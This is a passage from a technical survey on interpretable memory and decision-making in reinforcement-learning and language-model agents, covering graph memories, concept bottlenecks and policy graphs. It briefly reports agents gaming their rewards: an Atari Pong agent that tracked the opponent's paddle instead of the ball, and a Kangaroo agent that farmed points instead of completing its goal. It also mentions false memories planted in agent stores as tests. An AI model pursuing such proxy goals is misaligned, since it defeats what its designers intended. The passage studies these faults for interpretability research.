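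To choose the rules, a graph neural network turns the current observation and the long-term memory into vectors, mixing information between linked facts. The best version of the network, StarE-GNN, also takes in the annotations. Three separate parts of the model, or heads, then summarize these vectors using attention weights and estimate a value for each available rule. One head handles answering, another exploring and another forgetting, and the agent applies the rule with the highest value in each case. During training, the target for each estimate is

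y = r + γ · max Q(x′, h′),

where r is the reward, x′ is the next memory state and h′ ranges over the rules available there. For the answering head, γ is 0, because an answer earns its reward at once. For the others it is above 0, since exploring or forgetting pays off only if it helps the agent answer later questions.

A person can therefore see exactly how the agent reached its answer. It applied the "most recently added" rule, and the kitchen fact had the latest date. It is much harder to explain why the agent applied that rule, because the choice depends on a network that takes the whole memory as input. Deleting the fact about the floor lamp from memory could in principle change the agent's answer about where Sarah is, by changing which rule the network selects.

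In one recorded episode, the network favoured recently used facts early and recently added ones later. Kim and colleagues suggest that recently used facts are still likely to be true early in an episode, whereas the newest observations matter more later. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on interpreting a curve. Forcing the agent to use the other rule at those steps would show whether the switch improved its answers.

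### How much the choice of rule matters

The network's choices made little difference to the score. The table gives the average number of correct answers over five random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. "New order" is the held-out test, with the same rooms and movements as in training but the questions in a different order.

| How the agent decides | Training order | New order |
|---|---|---|
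| Learned choice of rules (StarE-GNN) | 46.72 (0.89) | 47.28 (0.98) |
| Learned choice, ignoring annotations and relation labels | 46.92 (0.41) | 46.04 (1.44) |
| Random choice of rules | 43.36 (0.83) | 46.28 (1.46) |
| One fixed rule of each kind | 44.48 (1.23) | 45.64 (1.21) |
| End-to-end Transformer | 18.60 (0.49) | 11.40 (2.42) |
| End-to-end LSTM | 13.20 (2.04) | 9.40 (2.58) |

On the held-out test, the best learned version answered one more question in 100 than an agent that chose its rules at random. With five seeds each, the difference has a standard error of about 0.8, so it could easily be chance. In the earlier RoomKG paper, Kim and colleagues picked the best of all 27 fixed combinations by training score, and that combination reached 46.52.

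With the questions in their training order, the learned agent beat the random agent by more than three points, far more than the spread between seeds. The gap narrowed on the new order because the random agent did better there, while the learned agent's score hardly changed. This may be because the network had partly fitted itself to the order of the training questions.

The design of the world also limits how much the choice of rule can achieve. If the agent has never seen an object, no rule can find it. If the object never moves, all its stored locations are the same, so all three rules give the same answer. Their answers can differ only for a moving object that the agent has seen in at least two rooms.

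The forgetting rules matter even less. The agent observes five or six triples per step, or at most about 600 per episode, and in these experiments it could store 512, so its memory would not fill up until about step 85 at the earliest. For most of each episode, the network's forgetting decision had no effect, but it was still recorded among the agent's choices. A readable record of decisions can make an agent look more deliberate than it is if most of those decisions change nothing.

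At the end of one test episode, the memory covered all 49 rooms and held 16 facts about the 18 static objects, but only 6 about the 18 moving ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as a summary shaped by the task, in which new facts displaced some of the moving objects once memory filled. Since memory filled so late, it seems more likely that the agent rarely came across those objects, which can leave a room before the agent gets there. Facts the agent never saw and facts it forgot are both missing from the final graph, so telling them apart would also require the log of deletions. The count also doesn't show how many of the six locations were still correct.

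Choosing what to remember matters much more when memory is limited. In *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability*, Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026) reduced the capacity to 128 facts and trained a network to keep or drop each triple as it arrived. The agent averaged 38.92 correct answers on the held-out test, compared with 31.96 for the best fixed rule, which stored only facts not already in memory. A rule that stored each fact with probability one half averaged 22.44. The standard deviations were about 3.1, 1.3 and 3.6, respectively, so these gaps are much harder to attribute to chance.

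Because the memory was readable and every decision concerned a named fact, the researchers could count what the network had learned to keep. Over 100 steps, it kept the agent's own location 98 times, kept 58 of 60 object locations, and dropped 332 of 400 links between rooms or to walls. This is close to a one-line rule that a person could write, which would keep locations and drop most of the map. Kim and colleagues did not include that rule as a baseline, so it is unclear whether the network's exceptions to it help.

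### Whether the networks had a fair chance

The end-to-end networks scored between 9 and 11 on the held-out test, roughly a quarter or a fifth of the graph-based agents' scores. The two groups faced different learning problems, so this gap does not by itself show that readable memory works better than hidden memory.

Each network had to choose an answer and a movement together, which gave 245 possible actions (49 rooms times five movements). Training lasted 200 episodes, or 20,000 steps, so each network tried each action about 80 times on average, across all the situations it met. The graph-based agents started with a route planner and a method for looking up facts. Even the learned meta-policy only had to choose among three sensible rules for each kind of decision. The high score of random choice shows how much these built-in components contributed.

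The networks also explored badly. In the earlier paper, the LSTM stopped finding new rooms at around step 30 and the Transformer at around step 50, while the graph-based agents visited all 49 rooms. An agent cannot remember what was in a room it never entered, so part of the gap comes from movement rather than memory. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the networks probably needed more training to benefit from longer histories, but they kept the number of episodes equal for fairness.

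A better test of memory would give the networks the same route planner, have them learn only the answers, and train them until their scores level off. For now, the results support building search and lookup into an agent that has little training time, but they don't show whether a network's hidden memory could do as well as the graph.

### Storing whole episodes

RoomKG's memory consists of single facts with dates. *A representational framework for learning and encoding structurally enriched trajectories* (Cătărău-Cotuțiu, Mondragón and Alonso, 2026) presents SETLE, a system that stores complete episodes instead. SETLE builds a layered graph of each episode that links objects, the agent's interactions with them, the resulting states, and affordances (the uses an object offers the agent). The graph also records whether the episode succeeded.

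While acting, the agent compares a graph of its last four states with the episodes in long-term memory and retrieves the most similar ones. It collects the nodes that its current graph lacks and gives each candidate i an attention weight,

αᵢ = softmax( ⟨W_q · query, W_k · candidateᵢ⟩ / τ ),

where the query is a vector for the last four states, training sets the matrices W_q and W_k, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best matches. The agent adds the highest-scoring nodes to its short-term graph. A network then converts the enlarged graph into a vector, from which the policy chooses an action.

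SETLE marks the source of each addition, so a person can list the objects and affordances that the agent took from past episodes. But SETLE compares episodes as vectors, and the reasons for a match can be hard to see. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, the network placed successful episodes in an empty room close to successful episodes in which the agent had to use a key to open a door. Cătărău-Cotuțiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network recognizes tasks with the same goal. However, the difference between the two tasks is what matters for an agent that needs to remember the key.

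The effects on performance were uneven in CREATE, a physics puzzle in which the agent places tools to move a ball. When the agent used the retrieved nodes only to select actions, one run had a large early advantage that later faded, and the other runs did about as well as the baseline. Rewards were higher and steadier when the agent also used the enlarged graph in training. The agent also tended to retrieve the same few episodes repeatedly, and the researchers had to add a penalty to stop it. RoomKG's use-based rules have a similar problem, because past retrieval makes future retrieval more likely.

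### Graph memories for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models usually keep the model fixed and store what they learn as text outside it. In *AriGraph*, Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2025) organize that text as a graph with a semantic part and an episodic part. After each observation, a language model extracts triples for the semantic part, and the observation becomes an episodic node linked to all of them. To retrieve information, the agent finds triples related to its current plan, follows their links to neighbouring triples, and looks up the past observations most closely connected to them. The agent did better in text games than several agents with other kinds of memory.

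AriGraph handles contradictions by replacing outdated facts. If the agent sees Sarah in the kitchen, the language model compares the new triple with the old ones about her and removes the one that places her in the living room. The original observation stays in episodic memory, so a person can still see what the agent used to believe and when. This avoids RoomKG's problem of conflicting facts, but it relies on the language model to recognize which facts conflict.

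*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division to groups of agents that play Minecraft, a game of survival and construction. Each agent has a private layer of dated memories and a layer of general lessons to share. At the end of each game day, it reviews what happened and updates both layers. Every two days, a language model merges the written lessons into a shared graph. It combines different wordings of the same lesson and notes when several agents have confirmed it. If two lessons conflict, the model checks whether they apply under different conditions, such as day and night, before deciding that one is wrong.

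To retrieve a lesson, OpenKAGE finds concepts that match the agent's goal and then follows links outwards. It scores a link from concept u to concept v as

score = z + log s,

where z measures how well the link fits the goal compared with the other links at u, and s counts how often the agents have retrieved v before. The system then follows links at random, favouring those with high scores. Between two equally relevant links, one to a concept with a count of 4 gets four times the weight of one to a concept with a count of 1, at a standard setting of the randomness. Because of this random step, the shared graph alone can't tell a person what an agent had in front of it at a given moment. That requires a record of what the system retrieved.

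Over 30 game days with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agents died 16.2 times on average with OpenKAGE and 27.9 times without any stored knowledge. Deaths that repeated an earlier one fell from 15.1 to 7.4. Six of 30 agents with OpenKAGE obtained obsidian, a rock needed to reach a dangerous region called the Nether, and four entered the region. No agent without stored knowledge did either. OpenKAGE also processed about four times as much text.

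Which part of the memory helped is less clear. When Yuan and colleagues removed the private layer, no agent reached obsidian, but deaths fell further, to 11.6. When they removed the links-based retrieval, again no agent reached obsidian, and deaths stayed about the same. The researchers accept that ten runs per condition are too few to show which components the results depend on.

Both systems settle most conflicts when they write to memory. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, argue that this can make errors permanent. If an online service fails a few times and an agent stores "the service is broken", it will stop trying the service and never find out that it works again. Their system, BeliefMem, keeps several possible conclusions, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supports it. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion with value p, the value becomes

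p′ = min( 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99 ).

Two observations of strength 0.7 would therefore raise a conclusion's value to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The agent sees the competing conclusions and their values whenever it retrieves the topic.

BeliefMem responds to contradictions more abruptly. When an observation supports a different conclusion about the same thing, the old conclusion drops to 0.25 but remains visible, and the system archives its previous value. The new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9, so a single sighting of Sarah in the kitchen would outrank any number of earlier sightings in the living room. This makes sense for a person who moves around, but less so for an unreliable service, where one misleading result can reverse the ranking. Liao and colleagues note that the values are confidence scores from a language model, not calibrated probabilities, so 0.9 does not mean that the conclusion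 is right nine times in ten.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, BeliefMem succeeded 59.9% of the time with half of its available memories and 58.7% with all of them. The best competing memory system reached 54.0%, and an agent without memory reached 22.4%. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected them nearly twice as often as a version that stored one conclusion at a time.

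The evidence that recording uncertainty caused the improvement is less convincing. Replacing BeliefMem's graded conclusions with single ones reduced its success rate to 28.7%, but several competing systems that also store single conclusions scored between 34% and 54%, so the replacement probably damaged something besides the record of uncertainty. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, the size of BeliefMem's lead over a system called Mem0 depends on which Mem0 result is used. BeliefMem scored 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini, while Mem0 scored 35.2 in the researchers' own run and 41.0 in the result its developers reported.

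### Which stored fact led to the action

People can inspect all of these stores, but this only shows what information the agent could have used. In OpenKAGE's experiments, two agents retrieved text containing the full procedure for making obsidian and tried to follow it for days without success. A person reading their memories would have expected them to succeed. Memory contents are an especially poor guide to what language-model agents will do, because the model reads the retrieved facts along with the rest of its prompt and may ignore or misread any of them.

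*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows that an agent can act on its written reasoning even when that reasoning contradicts its history. The experimenters gave file-moving agents pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. The small language model Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when its reasoning matched the prompt. When the experimenters substituted the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. Its history still included the fact that the file was locked, so someone who had read only the history would have predicted the wrong action in those 43 pairs.

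Other studies from 2026 change the memory itself. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) alters stored experience in four kinds of agent, using ten language models, to test whether the agents use it, and reports that they do not always do so. *ConMem* (2026) compares two responses to the same request, one with access to a particular memory and one without. An auditor then judges whether the agent used the memory and whether it helped, made no difference or did harm. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the agent only those memories that improve its answers in tests of this kind. In its experiments, this stopped the agent from adopting any of the false memories planted in the store.

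Removing memories one at a time can give the wrong answer about which ones affect an agent's behavior. Suppose an agent has stored both "Sarah is in the kitchen" and "Sarah is cooking at the stove". If a researcher removes only one, the agent still sends a visitor to the kitchen, so each fact appears irrelevant. *MeClear* (2026) raises this redundancy problem and the opposite case, in which records do harm only in combination. It measures the contribution of records in groups, which takes more tests, so it has to limit how many it runs.

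If the retrieval system never selects a memory, ordinary logs contain no evidence of what that memory would have done, so a fact can seem useless merely because it was never retrieved. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) therefore sets aside some places in the prompt for memories whose effects it estimates, instead of filling every place by the usual ranking.

The choice of measure also affects whether a memory appears to influence an agent. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) decides whether to keep a memory by replaying the decision it came from and checking how the memory affects that decision. Some memories of success made the successful action more probable without changing the agent's top choice, and others made it less probable. A test that recorded only the final action would have missed the influence of the first kind.

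RoomKG would suit this sort of test because it can be replayed exactly and its answering rules are explicit. In the example with Sarah, deleting the kitchen fact changes the answer under the "most recently added" rule, but deleting the living-room fact does not. Deleting the floor lamp should not change the answer either, and if it did, the cause would have to be the network that chooses the rule. Kim and colleagues publish the rule values and the contents of memory for a test episode, but report no deletions.

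## Agents that decide through named concepts

A readable memory shows what an agent could have used, but in most of the agents above, the policy also receives other information. Designers add a concept bottleneck to block that information. In a strict bottleneck, the policy receives only a layer of named values, such as "door open: no" and "carrying key: yes".

As with a readable graph, a person can check whether a mistake comes from a wrong fact or from the policy, and can correct the fact while the agent is running. If the agent keeps walking into a closed door because the layer contains "door open: yes", someone can change the value to "no", and the agent will use the corrected value to choose its next action.

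Koh and colleagues made the first systematic study of this design in 2020, for image classification. In one application, a network estimates features of a knee scan, such as joint spacing and bone spurs, and grades the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone.

### Two parts and a joint loss

An agent of this kind has a concept predictor, g, which turns the state s into a list of concept values, and a policy, f, which turns those values into an action:

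π(s) = f(g(s)).

In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) built such an agent for DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its predictor turns an image of the grid into 12 concept values. In two example scenes, correcting only the value for whether the door was open changed the agent's action.

Both parts are usually neural networks, and the standard way to train them together is to reduce a joint loss:

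L = L_RL + λ L_C.

A loss is a number that is high when a network does badly, and training adjusts the network to lower it. L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the agent towards actions that earn more reward. L_C is the concept loss, which measures how far the predicted concept values are from the correct labels. If the predictor gives "door open" a probability of 0.9, a common version of L_C adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, when the door is open and −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, when it is closed. The weight λ sets how much L_C counts relative to L_RL.

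If λ is too small, training does little to make the values match the concepts they are named after. When λ is zero, the bottleneck is an ordinary network layer, and the number labelled "door open" can represent anything that helps the agent earn reward.

If λ, the weight on the concept loss, is too large, the agent stops learning its task. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of agents with nine values of λ between 0.01 and 10, in games including one where they cook and deliver soup. Up to 0.5, the agents earned as much reward as agents without a bottleneck. Above 0.75 their rewards fell, and from 5 upwards they fell to zero in all but the simplest environment. Each training step moves the network in a direction that combines the task and concept losses, and at high λ the concept loss almost entirely determines that direction.

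These thresholds do not carry over to other agents. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a weight of λ = 10 and their agents learned well. The two losses have different sizes in different tasks, so designers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

Grupen also kept concept accuracy out of the reward. An agent rewarded for accurate concept values might learn to avoid situations where the concepts are hard to predict.

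### Correcting concepts while the agent runs

Zabounidis and colleagues tested corrections in a game of tag. Attackers try to reach a goal, while defenders try to keep them away or tag them out of the game. Each defender's network predicts five kinds of concept:

- Range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag.
- Strategy: whether the attackers are sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random.
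- Target: which opponent to pursue.
- Orientation and position: the angle and distance to each opponent.

In simulated games with two players a side, defenders with a strict bottleneck won 83% of the time, against 19% for defenders without concepts. The researchers then ran the same networks on real robots, which move differently from simulated ones, without retraining them. The bottleneck agent's win rate fell to 25%, while the agent without concepts won 35%. The agent without concepts had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, a routine that hardly depends on what the opponents do.

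When a program with access to the true values corrected every wrong concept at every step, the bottleneck agent won 95% of its games with the real robots. So its policy was still sound, and the errors came from the part that identifies concepts in the scene. The fault would have been much harder to locate in an ordinary network.

Correcting only some of the concepts gave stranger results:

| Concepts corrected | Wins in simulation | Wins with real robots |
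|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |
| Range, strategy and target | 84% | 20% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| Orientation and position only | 78% | 80% |

In three of these cases, the agent did worse with some true values than with none, but the evidence for this is weak. The drops in simulation are small enough to be chance, and with only 20 real games per condition, 25% and 20% differ by one win. It is harder to attribute to chance the gap between the defenders' 19 wins (95%) with every concept corrected and their 12 wins (60%) with strategy left uncorrected. They won 16 games when range and target were also left uncorrected, although the difference between 12 and 16 could be chance.

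Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that correcting range and target made the agent's predictions of strategy worse. Partial corrections can also do harm by removing one of two errors that cancel each other. Suppose a policy depends on the sum of two values, and the predictor sets one 3 units too high and the other 3 units too low. The sum is still right, so the agent acts correctly. Correcting only one value makes the sum wrong by 3, and correcting both makes it right again.

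Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, give a general definition of this problem. If R_S is a model's average loss after someone corrects the set of concepts S, and R_∅ is its average loss with no corrections, the harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅.

A positive value means the corrections made the model worse. One existing remedy is to train a model to perform well when all its concepts are correct, but Verghese and colleagues found that this does not reliably prevent harm when people correct only a few. They add a penalty whenever one more correction raises the loss. When they used both methods together, partial corrections harmed the model much less often and much less severely.

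Their experiments use classifiers, where a correction affects a single answer. In an agent, a correction also affects which situations come next, so one that improves a move could lead the agent into situations its predictor handles badly. Corrections are also usually partial in practice. The tag agent's bottleneck has 13 values even with two players a side, and nobody supervising a robot could check all of them several times a second.

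Correcting all of an agent's concept values does not always help. When Grupen replaced them with the true values in a game about harvesting fruit and cleaning a river, the average reward fell slightly. Grupen attributes this to leakage, which is information in the concept values beyond what their names describe. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard design does not prevent leakage.

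Ye and colleagues report that reward rose as they corrected more concepts, but their test was easier to pass. They added random errors to the concept values of a trained agent, so its policy could not have learned to compensate for them. They then corrected the concepts in order, starting with those that helped most on their own, which makes an early harmful correction unlikely. Raman and colleagues corrected random subsets instead, and found that corrections raised reward more when an algorithm had selected the concepts for their relevance to decisions.

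Some designs also let unnamed information past the bottleneck. Zabounidis and colleagues built a second agent with only range, strategy and target as concepts, plus a "residual" layer for anything else the policy might need. They used whitening to reduce the overlap between the residual and the concepts. This agent won 51% of its simulated games, against 23% for one with the same three concepts and no residual. With real robots it won 10% of its games, and correcting its concepts reduced that to zero. People can't correct the residual because they don't know what its values should be.

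### A shortcut in Pong

A bottleneck shows what values the policy receives, but if the policy is a neural network, people still can't see how it combines them. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents that make this step readable too. These agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), play Atari video games in three stages.

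The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. The third is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The researchers first train a small neural network to choose actions from the relations, then fit a tree that imitates it. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

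In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent's decision tree tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers traced this to the opponent, which is programmed to follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99% correlated, so the agent could play well by watching the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, because the agent had learned a side-goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions.

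They checked whether the agent depended on seeing its opponent by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. This confirmed the dependence that the tree had exposed. Maps of which pixels mattered to the deep networks had not revealed it. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the networks' play look sensible.

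A person correcting concepts during play would not have found the shortcut, because every value in the bottleneck was accurate and the fault was in how the policy used those values. The researchers fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

A different fault appeared in *Kangaroo*, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. The agent stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys because that earned more points. The researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and the agent then completed the level.

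Across nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as, or better than, deep networks that learned from the screen image. This is weaker evidence than it seems that readability doesn't reduce performance, because the SCoBots had human guidance (pruned concepts and, in some games, extra rewards) and nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. In a separate test, the researchers made the program miss 5% of objects and made the positions of the rest less accurate. Versions that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned about as well in every game except *Kangaroo*.

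The object list also limits what the agents can represent. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player has to find a way through a maze, which is not an object with a position and a speed. Delfosse and colleagues leave such concepts to future work.

### The cost of labels

The concept loss needs correct labels. In a game, a program can often read them from the source code, but for a task such as driving, someone has to supply them. Joint training uses a label for every state the agent visits, which required 1 million to 15 million labels in the five environments Ye and colleagues studied.

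Their method, LICORICE, divides a small budget of labels over several rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, and the program keeps a random sample of the states it visits. Consecutive states are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would waste effort.
2. Several separately trained concept predictors label the sample, and the program requests true labels for the states on which they disagree most.
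3. The program trains the agent's concept predictor on all the labels collected so far.
4. It freezes the predictor and trains the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

For concepts with distinct categories, the disagreement about a state is 1 minus the share of predictors that predict the most common category. If three of five predictors predict "open" and two predict "closed", the disagreement is 0.4. If all five predict the same category, the disagreement is 0, and labeling the state would probably improve the predictions little.

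The rounds matter because the agent visits different states as it improves. An untrained agent in DoorKey rarely gets through the door, so if the program used all its labels at the start, the predictor would learn little about the states beyond it.

The table compares the number of labels and gives LICORICE's reward as a share of the reward of an agent trained on true concept values. The labels in the last column came from GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

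| Environment | Labels, joint training | Labels, LICORICE | Reward, true labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 million | 500 | 100% | under 25% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | under 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | nearly 100% | under 25% |

With true labels, LICORICE matched joint training on reward while using 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. The most important part of the method varied by task. Reward fell to 53% in PixelCartPole, a pole-balancing task, when the method used a single round, and to 58% in DynamicObstacles when it did not select disputed states.

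The saving is real, but programs supplied the "human" labels in these tests, and people make mistakes. Each label also covers every concept in a state, so 300 labels in DoorKey contain 3,600 separate values.

GPT-4o got about 13% of the concepts wrong in DynamicObstacles and 30% in DoorKey, but more than 80% in Boxing and Pong, where a concept can have hundreds of possible values. Newer models may do much better, but some of the Pong concepts describe movement, which no labeller can read from a single image.

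### What the current observation leaves out

An agent has the same difficulty if its concept predictor sees only the current observation. Adding a concept called "the signal was red" does not help at the fork in the corridor, because the fork looks the same after either signal. If the colours are equally common, the predictor minimises its concept loss there by giving red a probability of 0.5 every time.

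Correcting that value by hand would probably not help either. The value would never have varied at the fork during joint training, so the policy would not have learned to use it to choose a turn. A policy trained separately on true concept values could use the correction, but the person would then be supplying the information that the agent should have remembered.

One remedy is to include some of the past in the input. SCoBots receive each object's previous position as well as its current one, which is enough to work out which way a ball is moving. An agent in the corridor would need a record that goes back to the signal.

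Another approach is to put a recurrent network before the concept bottleneck. The tag-playing agents of Zabounidis and colleagues have an LSTM there, and one of their concepts requires its memory. A defender's target is the opponent that was closest at the start, which the players' current positions do not reveal. The target changes only when someone tags that opponent.

In the corridor, an LSTM could carry the signal's colour to the fork, where the bottleneck would show "the signal was red" just before the agent turns. The remembered fact would be readable when the agent uses it, but the LSTM's memory would still be a list of unlabelled numbers. With the real robots, the strict agent's target was wrong 92% of the time, and the bottleneck can't show whether the LSTM had lost track of the target or the network had misread the scene. A correction changes the concept layer but not the LSTM,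 so the same error can return at the next step.

Memory can also come after the bottleneck. Grupen proposes, as future work, agents that use histories of their concepts. If the history were a plain log of past values, a person could read it and, at the fork, look up the entry for the signal. If a recurrent policy compressed the log, its memory would no longer consist of named concepts, even though all of its inputs did.

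*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) puts a concept layer inside a world model. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, so that the agent can practise on predicted experience. At each step, the layer turns the current image and the model's recurrent state into concepts such as "a mug is in the scene" or "the robot is grasping something". The model uses the layer's output to predict images and rewards, and the policy uses it to choose actions.

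Each concept is a list of numbers instead of a single value, and a residual carries information that no concept covers, so the bottleneck is not strict. An extra loss pushes the residual away from the named concepts.

The predictions were right 91.9% of the time on average, in recordings of a robot arm moving household objects. Some objects were small and others were at times completely hidden, so the recurrent state could in principle help by preserving facts the camera no longer shows, but the average does not show how often it did. Most concepts concern which objects are present, so if most objects are missing from most scenes, a model could score well by usually predicting that they are absent.

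Balloch wanted the concepts mainly to help the robot adapt when its task changed. When the robot had to pick up a different object, or when an obstacle appeared or disappeared, the model with concept labels adapted faster than one with the same layer but no labels. It had no clear advantage when the object or the robot started in a different place; the concepts described which objects were present but not their positions.

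## Graphs drawn from watching an agent's behaviour

A policy graph shows how often an agent takes each action in each described situation. Drawing one requires only recordings of the agent's behaviour, so the method works on an existing agent, whereas designers have to build a concept bottleneck into an agent before training it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues draw policy graphs without access to the agent's program, internal state or reward function. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) applies the method to hand-written robot controllers and to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with and without neural networks.

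Drawing the graph doesn't change the agent, so its performance stays the same. The graph also summarizes behaviour across many episodes, while the values in a concept bottleneck describe one decision at a time. However, the observer has to decide what is worth describing.

### Building the graph

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*, built policy graphs for Cartpole, a simulated cart that moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The procedure has four steps:

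1. Choose the descriptions. The simulator gives the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and velocity of the pole. The researchers replaced these four numbers with yes-or-no descriptions. For example, "pole falling left" is true if the pole leans left and is moving further left.
2. Record the agent. They ran each agent 2,000 times, for up to 200 steps a run, and saved the situations and actions.
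3. Merge situations. All moments with the same answers become one node, however much their exact numbers differ.
4. Count what happens next. Each link gets a probability, which is the share of visits to a node in which the agent took a certain action and arrived at a certain next node.

In symbols, the last step is

P(a, s′ | s) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times the agent acted in situation s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of times it then took action a and reached s′. In 1,000 episodes of the corridor, for example, the agent steps forward from a look-alike cell 10,000 times and reaches the fork 1,000 times, so the link to the fork has a probability of 0.1.

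Graphs grow quickly as the observer adds descriptions. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) studies Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. It uses ten descriptions, such as what each cook is holding and which move leads to the nearest dish. Each has four to eight possible values, which makes 37,324,800 combinations. No set of recordings would cover them all, so when a situation has no node, the program uses a node that differs in a single description.

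A more detailed graph has more specific nodes but fewer observations for estimating each node's probabilities. A less detailed graph gives steadier estimates, but a node may combine situations that the agent treats differently.

### Asking questions of the graph

Hayes and Shah used their graphs to answer three kinds of question. "What will you do when X is true?" requires an average over all the nodes that fit X, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

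P(a | X) = Σ P(a | s) P(s) / Σ P(s), summing over every s that fits X.

To answer "When do you do a?", the program lists the nodes in which a is the most common action. For a delivery robot, the answer might be that it moves north when it has the part and is south of the delivery area. In Overcooked the list can be very long, and Domènech i Vila and colleagues suggest looking for the few descriptions that are enough to predict the action.

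The question "Why didn't you do a?" is harder to answer. The program looks for similar nodes in which a is the most common action and reports how their descriptions differ from that of the current node. Suppose the corridor graph includes the signal's colour and someone asks why the agent didn't turn right. The most similar node in which the agent most often turns right is "at the fork, signal was green", so the program answers that the signal was not green.

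This works well because only one description differs. In another case, Domènech i Vila and colleagues asked why a cook holding a dish had not moved up, and the program returned similar situations in which the cook did move up. In one of them the nearest soup was above the cook, so a reader could guess that the cook was heading for soup. But other descriptions differed too, and the researchers concede that the output is arguably not an explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that a true "why not" answer needs a causal model, because recordings contain little or nothing about actions the agent rarely takes.

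### Letting an algorithm form the groups

Topin and Veloso (2019) used an algorithm to decide which situations belong together. According to Saulières, each node in their abstract policy graphs groups states in which the agent takes the same action and similar features are important. The node shows the action, and the links show how likely each next node is. People don't have to choose descriptions in advance, but they must work out what the states in a node have in common. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) object that these graphs have no verbal labels and can become too large when the agent acts partly at random.

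Their own method, CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), forms groups first and labels them afterwards. It takes at most 500 steps of recorded behaviour and mixes in artificial data points spread evenly over the possible values. A decision tree learns to separate the real points from the artificial ones, and its branches divide the real points into clusters. Cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives a coarser or finer graph. CAPS chooses the level that minimizes

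V + H + λ|C|,

where |C| is the number of nodes and λ sets the penalty for a large graph. V measures how badly the graph predicts the agent's own estimates of future reward. H is the average *entropy* of the agent's actions within a node, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 if the agent always does the same thing, and 1 bit if it chooses evenly between two actions.

CAPS then labels each group with descriptions from a user-supplied list. It includes a description if it is true of a large enough share of the states in the group. Hayes and Shah's method required a description to be true of all of them, which sometimes left a group without a label. The looser rule can produce labels that convey very little. One Cartpole label amounts to the pole standing up while the cart moves left or right, somewhere on the left or in the middle.

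The graphs are more informative in Mountain Car, where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to build up speed by rolling back and forth. The graph shows that the agent stops accelerating once it is high on the opposite slope, which a newcomer might take for a mistake. Lay readers understood this graph far better than two earlier kinds of graph.

CAPS also marks "critical" nodes, those where the agent's action has the lowest entropy. To answer a "why not" question, it forces the agent to take a different action at such a node, lets it resume its usual policy, and reports how long the task takes and how likely the agent is to fail. Because this is an intervention, it gives better evidence about an action's consequences than comparing similar nodes does. It shows that the chosen action was better than the alternative, but the network may have selected it for some other reason.

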